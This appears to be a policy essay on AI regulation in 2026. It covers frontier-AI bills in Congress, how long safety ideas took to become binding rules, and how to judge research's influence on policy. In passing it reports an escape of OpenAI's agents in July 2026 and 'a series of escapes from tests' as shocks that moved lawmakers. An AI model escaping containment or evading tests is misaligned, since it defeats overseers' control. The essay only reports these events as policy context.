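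The 2026 statement addresses the same competitive problem, but its signatories may have learned about it mostly at work. In February, Anthropic had dropped its firm promise to pause, partly because it doubted that it would help to stop alone. The signatories could have made their request without having read GovAI's paper.

Dario Amodei gave a more detailed plan in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If a company would otherwise take 120 days to get from one such model to the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 180–210 days, cutting the pace by a third or more. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with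 the older model during the wait.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has not always lobbied for rules this strict. In June, it argued in a policy framework that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a rigorous federal regime. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the main bill already before Congress and thought it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was.

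Proposals to pace AI development have not yet produced any limits. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the employees' statement, an unusually clear link between a document and a bill. The bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems, but tracking alone would not slow progress. The lawmakers behind the three state laws on frontier AI hope the companies will act instead. In a September letter available from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, so they evidently don't expect their own laws to be enough.

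### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broad proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAIP had wanted one, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), except for the row on earlier research.

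| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | The developer needs approval | The model must meet government standards |
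| Pacing | Not covered directly | Not covered directly | CAISI could limit the growth of capabilities, or of the inputs to development |
| Closest earlier research | Private regulators (2019), compute thresholds (2023) | Licensing (2023) | Liability (2024), capability evaluations, pacing |

The FRONTIER Act has the longest traceable history of these proposals. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies. Fathom, which promotes this approach, welcomed the bill because it would license competing verification organisations and hold them to a single public standard. The July 2026 version also defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Its drafters could have taken the number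 from *Frontier AI Regulation*, Biden's order or California's law.

The revised FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors turned the draft's part on frontier AI into a bill in only seven weeks, which is very fast for Congress. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The revised bill removes that problem, but it lacks the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with Trahan. The two are still talking.

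Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the licensing idea of 2023. It may draw more directly on the Trump administration's current practice, since Hashim and colleagues observe that the bill would in effect formalise it.

The SAFE AI Act borrows from the widest range of sources. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which puts another of Green-Lowe's orphaned policies into draft legislation. Gabriel Weil, a member of CAIP's board, had published a detailed analysis of such liability in January 2024. The government evaluators would have much the same position as METR's staff at Anthropic. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, and so could ban fully automated AI research. It would first have to decide how to measure capability growth, which Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about.

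Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That delay is longer than the time between the Mythos announcement and this draft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who is so slow that he takes a day to say hello.

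None of the three is close to becoming law. In September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That month, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors must reintroduce any unfinished bill.

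Democrats will then control Congress, which should help the sponsors get hearings and votes. But President Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Segerie counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, and thought only about three would push for safety even if it hurt their own interests. By that count, the critics are right that these bills need more advocates. Some of what the bills propose may still happen without Congress. The White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

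## How long each idea took to reach policy

The time an idea takes to become policy depends heavily on which events mark the start and end, so this section gives four dates for each of the five measures that succeeded. The first written statement is the earliest public document containing the core of the idea. The first specific proposal is the earliest one specifying who would have to do what. The third date is when a company first adopted the measure voluntarily or a government first acted on it. The first binding duty is the adoption of a rule that every company in some class must obey. The figures in brackets are months since the previous date.

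| | First written statement | First specific proposal | First adoption or government act | First binding duty | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | August 2021 | July 2023 (+23) | October 2023 (+3) | October 2023 (+0) | 26 |
| Chip export controls | April 2020 | April 2020 (+0) | August 2022 (+28) | October 2022 (+2) | 30 |
| Capability evaluations | March 2023 | May 2023 (+2) | July 2023 (+2) | June 2024 (+11) | 15 |
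| If-then commitments | September 2023 | September 2023 (+0) | September 2023 (+0) | September 2025 (+24) | 24 |
| AI safety institutes | August 2021 | June 2023 (+22) | November 2023 (+5) | None | More than 64 |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. August 2021 is the date of Whittlestone and Clark's monitoring proposal, which is only a distant precursor of a compute threshold. The Commerce Department notified Nvidia of its licence requirement by letter in August 2022 and issued the general rule in October. The institutes have no binding date because neither the British nor the American one can make a company hand over a model. The AI Act gave the European Commission's AI Office that power in June 2024, so the delay would be 34 months if the office counts as an institute.

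The end date is just as uncertain. The European Union adopted its testing requirement in June 2024, began to apply it in August 2025 and could not fine anyone for ignoring it until August 2026. The lag for capability evaluations is therefore 15, 29 or 41 months, depending on which date is used.

### If-then commitments, date by date

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments eight months later, on 21 May 2024. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and large developers had to obey it from January 2026. Those dates were 24 and 27 months after Anthropic's policy took effect.

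Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, publishing its framework only days before the Seoul summit.

Measuring from METR's proposal instead of Anthropic's policy shortens every lag by a week, while measuring from Shevlane and colleagues' call for pauses after bad test results adds four months. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper explains the idea more fully than either, but it came out four months after companies signed the Seoul commitments, so measuring from it would make that lag negative. The idea began earlier than any of these documents, but the date is unknown because METR developed its proposal in private.

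The other measures also depend on which document is treated as the founding one. The next table gives the months from an earlier and a later candidate to the first adoption or government act.

| | Earlier candidate | Later candidate | Months to first act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | OpenAI's *AI and compute*, May 2018 | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | 65 or 3 |
| Chip export controls | Khan and Flynn, April 2020 | Khan, January 2021 | 28 or 19 |
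| Capability evaluations | Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | 23 or 2 |
| If-then commitments | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 or 0 |
| AI safety institutes | Whittlestone and Clark, August 2021 | Macon-Cooney and colleagues, June 2023 | 27 or 5 |

The lag for compute thresholds varies by a factor of more than 20, depending on the start date. Counting from 2018, when OpenAI published measurements but no proposal, supports the criticism that research is slow to reach policy. Counting from July 2023 gives a lag of three months, but officials were already looking for ideas by then. August 2021 is a compromise, and another date in between would be about as easy to defend.

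### What the lags have in common

The three ideas that predate ChatGPT took 26 to 28 months to reach a first act, and the two later ones took four months or less. Most of this apparent acceleration is illusory, because four of the five first acts fell between July and November 2023, eight to twelve months after ChatGPT's release, whether the idea was two years old or new. For those four, the lag mainly measures how long before ChatGPT the idea was written down. The table also can't include an idea from 2023 that will take ten years to reach policy.

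Voluntary adoption came sooner than law. Companies took four months to promise to test for dangerous capabilities, and a legal duty to do so took 15. Anthropic adopted if-then commitments as soon as they were published, and the first law to enforce them took two years. But compute thresholds and chip controls had no voluntary stage, and both became binding within two months of the government's first action. The president and the Commerce Department could act under laws that Congress had passed long before. The slow step seems to be passing a new law.

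The chip controls are the clearest case of an idea whose authors held office, yet they took the longest of the four measures that became binding. They were issued before ChatGPT could speed them up, and the administration spent months talking to allies. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) asked why Biden's officials acted when they did instead of spending longer winning over the Netherlands and Japan, whose participation would make the equipment controls more effective. A longer delay might therefore have produced a better rule. Holding office may have helped the researchers get a strict rule more than a quick one, though a single case can't settle that.

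The five cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how fast ideas generally become policy. If the six stalled proposals are added, only four of the eleven ideas have produced a binding duty, which is too few to calculate a median delay yet. One of the stalled proposals, the windfall clause, dates from 2020.

### Asbestos, cattle and a decade or more

Thirty months is short by the standards of other fields. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible describe a framework for studying policy change over "a decade or more". They argue that specialists in rival coalitions make most policy, and that these specialists hold stable beliefs and tend to screen out contrary evidence. Major change therefore usually needs a shock from outside the field, such as a shift in public opinion or a new government. The 2007 version, which drew on dozens of case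 studies, added shocks inside the field and negotiated agreements between coalitions as other possible causes.

Such shocks came from outside, as with ChatGPT, and from inside, as with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A month after disclosing the escape, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

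Sabatier and Weible also distinguish new policy fields from mature ones, where agencies and interest groups have specialised for years. In 2023 AI safety was a new field with few entrenched opponents, which may be why its ideas reached policy quickly. If so, the next ideas should take longer, because companies, agencies and campaigners have now taken sides. The lobbying against SB 1047 was an early sign of this.

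Studies of health and environmental hazards have found much longer delays. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) drew on case studies of asbestos, industrial chemicals, overfishing and other hazards. Effective action often came years or decades after a problem was identified, and in some cases more than a century later. *Late lessons from early warnings on PFAS* (Hansen, Bunde and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar delay for PFAS, a family of chemicals. Scientists began to learn several decades ago that these might be toxic and persist in the environment, but regulators have acted only in the last few years.

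Delays are long even where officials have a procedure. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, found that restricting a newly recognised chemical threat in the EU takes more than two years at best and more than 22 at worst, according to the Green European Journal. Officials have three weeks to let a chemical onto the market. In medicine and public health, Public Health Post's *Can Science Lead to Real-World Change More Efficiently?* cites an often-quoted gap of 17 years between scientific consensus and changes in practice, and says efforts to shorten it have achieved little or nothing.

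However, the AI delays are counted from the first proposal for a remedy, whereas asbestos researchers count from the first credible warning of harm. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might one day take control. Counting from that warning, the delay before Biden's order would be 72 years, longer than many of the environmental delays. The early AI rules were also easy to follow. A company can report a training run much more easily than a city can dig up its lead pipes.

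The European Environment Agency's cases partly support both sides of the argument about research. One of the twelve lessons is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" and act when there are reasonable grounds for concern. In many cases enough was known long before regulators acted, but the information didn't reach the right people early enough or they discounted it. Segerie makes essentially the same complaint about AI. Another lesson is to pay for research and monitoring. Britain identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, but didn't begin experiments on whether cattle could catch the related sheep disease until 1996. In the meantime the government cited a lack of evidence as reassurance, although nobody was looking for any.

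### How long the measures lasted

Quick adoption matters less if the policy is short-lived, so the next table shows how long each measure lasted before it was revoked or substantially weakened.

| | Adopted | What happened next | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US compute reporting | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | 15 |
| Chip export controls | October 2022 | Trump announced H200 sales to China in December 2025 | 38 |
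| EU testing duty | June 2024 | Still in force | 30 so far |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | 29 |
| US AI safety institute | November 2023 | Lutnick renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025 | 19 |
| UK AI safety institute | November 2023 | Renamed, but still testing models | 37 so far |

The American reporting duty lasted little more than half the time the idea had taken to become law. An order in the Federal Register (2025) also directed three of Trump's advisers to review immediately everything agencies had done under Biden's order. According to Longterm Wiki, no model reached the threshold of 10^26 operations before the revocation. If so, the threshold never applied to a finished model. For almost a year after the revocation, until SB 53 took effect, no American rule in force required developers to report a model because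 of the compute used to train it.

Executive action was the fastest way to create a binding duty, but also the easiest to reverse. The EU put its threshold in legislation, which no single official can cancel. The chip controls were also executive action but lasted longer, probably because Trump shared their aim. Officials still had to rewrite the original test for chips after only a year.

Anthropic's pause promise lasted 29 months, or 13 if one thinks it became conditional with the wider exception for competitors, which Williams and Freund trace to October 2024. Anthropic has been revising the policy more often. It issued four revisions in the 29 months up to version 3.0, and had reached version 3.4 less than five months later. Most of the recent changes were small, but an outsider studying the text now has weeks rather than months before it changes.

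A measure can also become obsolete while still in force. California's compute threshold had applied for only 11 months when Kaplan disclosed how many of Anthropic's models fell below it. Capability tests become obsolete too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

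### Two years of waiting, at twice the speed

The four binding duties took about two years on average, and AI now changes more in two years than it did when researchers first proposed them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The pace may since have doubled again, at least at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

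If that pace held steady, a two-year lag would contain as much progress as four years at the earlier rate, or between 2.6 and 6 years across METR's range. If an idea first written down in December 2026 took as long as the four in the table, it would become a binding duty between March 2028 and June 2029. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. If the extrapolation is right, a new idea that moves at the usual speed will come too late to govern that change.

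Four of the five ideas went from a specific proposal to a first act in five months or less, so a researcher who turns an existing idea into a usable text could still affect what happens in 2027. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on 18 November, is such a text. It proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute between uses such as serving customers, safety research and making models more capable, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then shift compute away from improving capabilities. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027, six weeks after publication, would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year.

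Nineteen days later, California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the share of their compute that companies can use for AI research and development. It would also make them wait before using a new model for that work, as Amodei had suggested in November. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports the bill and says it would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. There is no sign that Becker took the limits from Larsen and Dean, and he had probably begun drafting before they published. The bill has not passed, but its details are now open to amendment, which gives researchers specific provisions to work on.

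Researchers can also help officials apply existing laws, which doesn't require waiting for a legislature. Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote their guide to implementing SB 53 for this purpose, and one of them, Michael Chen, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. They write that lawmakers may entrench a bad policy if they act early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence for later laws. That works only if officials can revise the rules about as fast as the evidence changes, so a proposal that contains a number should also specify who can change it and how quickly.

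Some proposals may stop being workable before anyone adopts them. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A, a scheme for international control of AI. According to backslashN, Plan A would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Kaplan's figures suggest that much smaller clusters may soon be enough for dangerous use.

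## How much credit the research deserves

Counterfactual credit is the part of an outcome that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without the research. If a government adopts something like a think tank's proposal two years after it was published, nobody can observe what the government would have done without it, so any claim about the proposal's influence is partly a guess.

### From 40% to 60%

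Suppose research raised a rule's chance of adoption from 40% to 60%. If the government adopts the rule, there is a one-in-three chance (20 ÷ 60) that it would not have done so without the research, assuming the research never made adoption less likely. On average, then, the researchers can claim a third of the credit for the rule.

Suppose a rule was certain to come and research brought it forward by a year. The research then deserves credit for whatever the rule achieved in that year, which is usually a larger share of the total if the rule is short-lived. Biden's executive order required companies to report large training runs, and that requirement lasted 15 months, until Trump took office. If research brought the order forward by a year, the requirement would otherwise have lasted only three months, and the research would deserve credit for 80% of the time it was in force.

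Counterfactual credit for different causes can add up to more than 100%. If a rule needed both a public shock and a finished draft, it would not have happened if either had been missing, so each deserves full credit. Two groups can both truthfully tell a donor that a law would not exist without them, but a donor who funds both has paid for only one law.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists use process tracing to work out what caused a single event. Bennett compares it to detective work in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*. The investigator lists the possible explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for them. To trace influence on policy, the investigator asks who would have told whom what, when, and with what effect.

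*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests of an explanation, including the hoop test and the smoking-gun test. A hoop test looks for something that must exist if the explanation is true. For example, a paper that came out after officials made a decision can't have caused it, but an earlier date proves little. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be hard to explain in any other way, which *Qualitative Methods*, a guide for evaluators, calls evidence that they would "love to find". An example is an internal memo in which an official copies a paragraph from a paper and recommends adopting it.

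Weaker evidence, such as two documents that use the same round number, is called "straw in the wind" evidence. "Doubly decisive" evidence would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but it is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators.

The table gives invented figures for someone who starts out 50% confident that research led to a rule.

| Test | Chance the evidence exists if research led to the rule | Chance if it did not | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after finding it absent |
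|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 3% | 97% | 5% |

The last column applies only if the investigator was able to look for the evidence. TASO's *Process tracing* distinguishes evidence that contradicts an explanation from evidence that is unavailable, which only limits how confident anyone can be. The drafts of Biden's order are unavailable, and so are the private discussions in which METR developed if-then commitments.

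Bennett also advises investigators to be equally tough on every explanation. Someone who studies each CSET paper closely but skims the Trump administration's export decisions will probably conclude that CSET was responsible. Research and rivalry with China could also both be part of the explanation. In a 2019 addendum, Collier cites Sherry Zaks's work on rival explanations that can be true together.

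### A question that evaluators can answer

John Mayne, an adviser on measuring public programmes, proposed a more modest method in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008). He thought that the question "To what extent has the programme caused the outcome?" may have no meaningful answer when many things influenced the result. Evaluators can usually judge whether it is reasonable to conclude that the programme made a difference.

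Evaluators start by writing down the chain of events through which the programme should have worked, including its assumptions and the other likely influences. They gather the existing evidence for each link, look for more where it is weak, and revise the account. If the expected events happened and other influences don't explain them, the programme probably contributed. Itad's *Tools and Tips* (2021), which applies the method to advocacy, warns that the method can't establish a return on investment. Donors therefore can't use it to calculate how much a single law cost them.

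Mayne also separates what an organisation controls, what it influences directly and what it influences indirectly. METR controlled its tests of GPT-4. It directly influenced the companies that supplied the models, and probably influenced the White House mostly through them. Evidence that METR ran good tests is therefore only weak evidence that it changed government policy.

### What officials take from research

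In the 1960s the US government asked Carol Weiss, later a Harvard professor, to evaluate part of its War on Poverty. Weiss wrote three volumes and heard nothing back, according to Dale (2003), and went on to study what happens to such work. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes Weiss's 1977 conclusion that officials use research less to arrive at solutions than "to orient themselves to problems".

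Ten years later, Weiss reported in *Evaluation for Decisions* that a single study rarely changes the programme it examined. Yet officials firmly believed that ideas from research influenced them, and case studies tended to support this. Researchers call this gradual effect "enlightenment". Daviter (2015) writes in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process* that Weiss thought it could take five or ten years or more, and that scholars still know little about how it happens.

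Weiss later studied DARE, a programme in which American police officers visited schools to warn children about drugs. According to *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from one of Weiss's guest lectures, between 60% and 80% of school districts ran DARE when randomised evaluations began to find that its pupils were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Districts kept it anyway, some because they liked children getting to know a police officer. About eight years after the first results, many of the 16 districts in Weiss's study had cut it back or dropped it. But by then teenage drug use no longer seemed like a crisis, so even here it is hard to say how much the research contributed to those decisions.

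The specific AI proposals moved much faster than Weiss's pattern, but the general idea that computing power drives AI progress fits it better. OpenAI published its chart of training compute in 2018, officials restricted AI chips in 2022, and Biden's 2023 order used training compute as a trigger. By then, an official could have held the idea without reading any paper about it.

This may be research's most important contribution, but it is also the hardest to prove. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh Insights on Measuring Research Use* quotes Weiss's remark that some contributions may "not be visible to the naked eye". That is plausible but convenient for researchers, because no evidence could count against a claim of invisible influence. Better measures might help, and *The Last 20 Years of Empirical Research on Government Utilization* (Nelson, Lindsay and Bozeman, 2023) puts them first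 among eight recommendations for studying how governments use social science.

### Five measures and four questions

The next table leaves out invisible influence and considers only what someone could check, except in the last column, which is necessarily a guess.

| | Did the idea come first? | Does the rule copy specific content? | Is there a known carrier? | Would something similar have come anyway? |
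|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Yes, by less than four months | The number 10^26, which others could have chosen | RAND staff, reportedly | Some reporting duty, probably; one based on compute, perhaps |
| Chip export controls | Yes, by two and a half years | Yes on factories; the chip ban contradicts the advice | Khan and his colleagues | Tool controls, probably; a general ban on AI chips, perhaps later |
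| Capability evaluations | Yes, by four months | Self-copying as a danger to test for | Companies that had worked with METR | Tests for hacking and weapons, probably; for self-copying, later |
| If-then commitments | Yes, but in private | Thresholds and protections set in advance | Christiano, Karnofsky and Anthropic | Company safety policies, yes; promises to stop, probably not |
| AI safety institutes | Only as a general idea | No | None for the decision, several for the work afterwards | In Britain, yes, but with less expertise |

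Research deserves the most credit for if-then commitments. Without it, companies would still have published some safety policy, but probably not one that tied protections to thresholds (high confidence). Research also deserves most of the credit for how evaluators first tested models for self-copying, but much less for the decision to test models at all (fairly high confidence).

Without the CSET group, the United States would probably still have tightened its controls on chipmaking tools. But there is perhaps an even chance that it would have left most sales of AI chips unrestricted until after ChatGPT's release (medium confidence).

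Researchers probably supplied the idea of using compute as a legal trigger, but it is unclear whether they also supplied the specific threshold (low confidence). Sunak would probably have set up an institute even if none of the earlier papers had been written, though it could have done little without the people he hired from the field (medium confidence).

### Who gains from a story of influence

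A lot of money depends on these judgements. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. It funds GovAI, which spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice its 2024 spending. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes the group's work as "directly informing policymaking processes" in Britain, Europe and the United States. That phrase is broad enough to cover both a paragraph that a minister copied into a law and a briefing that nobody used.

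GovAI has a stronger claim to credit when it names a specific role, such as Anderljung's in drafting the European Code. Its report for 2025 also counts papers, events and requests for advice, but in Mayne's terms GovAI controls or directly influences most of these, and they are several steps away from a rule.

Funders that hope for successes also have a reason to see them in their grantees' work. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy cites the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, and says that such stories inspire its grants.

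Hostile critics have a different reason to exaggerate the researchers' influence. David Sacks blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", an accusation that is plausible only if the network has achieved something. Politico ran a headline about the network taking over Washington. Insiders and their opponents agree that the researchers are powerful, but both gain from saying so. Advocates such as Green-Lowe have the opposite incentive, because their case for funding advocacy is stronger if research achieves little.

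Statements that give credit to others are more believable. Anthropic credited METR with originating the framework behind its own policy. Buchanan gave much of the credit for the chip controls to Sullivan and Biden, and Estevez gave some to a Trump official.

The case for crediting research with if-then commitments rests mostly on documents: METR's proposal, Anthropic's acknowledgement, and a British government paper that uses METR's terms. Documents also show that the 2022 rule resembles Khan's advice on factories and that he worked in the White House. But the account of how he and his colleagues persuaded other officials comes from interviews years later, as does Chhabra's statement that language models were a big focus in 2022. TIME's account of Sunak's questions in Downing Street also depends on memory.

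Politico's report on RAND's role in Biden's order falls somewhere in between. It drew on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, but people can overstate their influence to colleagues as well as to donors.

Bennett points out that honest witnesses can mislead too, because each saw only part of what happened. An official who worked with CSET will remember CSET, and may never have heard of someone in another department who suggested the same thing. Citations can also mislead. Daviter notes that much of the literature treats political use of research as finding support for a position that officials have already chosen. Kendler quoted the national commission's report to exporters after the rule was out, so the quotation is only weak evidence that the report influenced the rule.

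### Would ChatGPT and China have been enough?

Sceptics can argue that officials would have regulated AI whatever researchers wrote, because ChatGPT alarmed the public and both American parties wanted to hold China back. The British institute is good evidence for this view, because nobody had published a detailed proposal for one before Sunak acted.

But a shock better explains why a government acts than what it chooses to do. Rivalry with China led Trump's officials to restrict named companies and Biden's to restrict a whole class of chips. Before ChatGPT, the European Commission had drafted an AI Act without a compute threshold, and Biden's White House had published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that dealt with problems such as bias and privacy. If nobody had written about frontier models, officials looking for ideas in 2023 might well have relied more on work of that kind, and governments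 might still have made rules, but about other dangers.

People who already have a draft ready have an advantage when a policy window opens. Weiss found that policymakers are more open to new information early in the process than later. But a ready draft can still fail, as licensing did in 2023. So some of these rules probably would not have taken their present form without the research, but the research alone was never enough.

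### Papers and the people who wrote them

Another objection is that most of the credit belongs to office-holders and advocates who happened to have written papers, rather than to the papers themselves. This is largely true for the chip controls, since the final rule contradicted some of the papers' advice.

Research can also influence policy through the knowledge that researchers bring into government. Weiss observed that many government decisions are never formally made but emerge from small steps by people acting on what they already know. Hiring can therefore determine what an organisation is able to do. Khan brought years of work on the chip supply chain into the White House. Crediting his job but not his research assumes that an appointee without that background would have helped write much the same rule.

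The objection is much stronger for Congress. Weiss found that legislators trusted interest groups more than researchers, because they knew what a lobbyist wanted but wondered what an academic might be hiding. According to the MIT notes, Weiss thought enlightenment was much less common in the legislature than in the bureaucracy. Legislators read for only about ten minutes a day, usually material their staff had picked, and mostly used research to back positions they already held. Lobbyists could also tell them exactly which words in a bill to change.

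In the United States, the White House, the Commerce Department and several companies took up the researchers' ideas, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Green-Lowe's complaint about the shortage of advocates is most convincing when applied to Congress.

Counting job titles also makes the line between research and advocacy look clearer than it is. In *Heramb Podar's Quick takes*, Podar complains that a lot of policy research seems to have an agenda and tries to persuade readers when it should inform them. If Podar is right, the field has more advocates than Green-Lowe counted. But Podar also fears that such papers make the field lose its legitimacy, and legislators who suspect academics of hidden motives would then have good reason for their suspicion.

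### When influence does harm

If research makes a rule 20 percentage points more likely and the rule does harm, the researchers deserve blame for those 20 points. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser raised doubt about which goals do more good than harm, and evidence that research influenced policy does not settle it.

Researchers also can't choose who will use a power they helped create. Podar thought Biden's chip controls were a step in the right direction but worried that officials' goals differed from the field's. Trump later made chip sales part of trade negotiations, and his Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

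Some people in the field now suspect that its work behind the scenes has done more harm than good. They think the chip controls encouraged an arms race with China, company promises delayed binding rules, and Biden's order made extinction a partisan subject by combining it with more familiar disputes about AI. Britain has still not followed the Seoul agreements with a law, which lends some support to the criticism of company promises. The criticism of the chip controls is harder to assess, because China had already set out to replace American chips.

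Leicht (2024), who worked at the think tank KIRA, made a more careful version of the argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*. Leicht thought that safety advocates had tried to do too much with the opportunity that ChatGPT created. They asked for rules against dangers that did not exist yet, so the drawbacks came before any benefits. Their warnings about engineered pathogens left some officials more alarmed than the evidence justified, which hurt the advocates' credibility. Their opponents learned how to organise from the fight over SB 1047.

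Leicht doubted that the whole effort had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely, since moderate accidents would probably have drawn attention to the danger anyway. He thought the advocates would have done better to focus on building and protecting the AI safety institutes, which had gained expertise and made few enemies.

Two years later, Leicht looks right about several things. Trump revoked Biden's order within two months of the article, and in 2026 it was a new model's hacking ability and a series of escapes from tests that changed attitudes in Washington. But the opposition did not stop California from passing SB 53, a weaker law than SB 1047, in 2025. The institutes were also less safe from politics than he had hoped, since the Trump administration gave the American one a new mission and briefly asked companies to withhold new models from the British one.

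Leicht's advice also assumes, as he acknowledged, that smaller accidents will come before a catastrophe. If the first serious accident is also the worst, waiting for a better opportunity would be a terrible mistake. When the accidents of 2026 happened, lawmakers already had thresholds, safety frameworks and trained evaluators to build on.

There is some direct evidence of benefit. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's policy made its models harder to misuse for weapons, and the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Nobody knows whether either prevented a disaster. The case is probably strongest for capability evaluations, because a test imposes no restrictions by itself and people who disagree about policy can all use the result. Export controls could do much more good or much more harm, depending partly on how China responds over many years.
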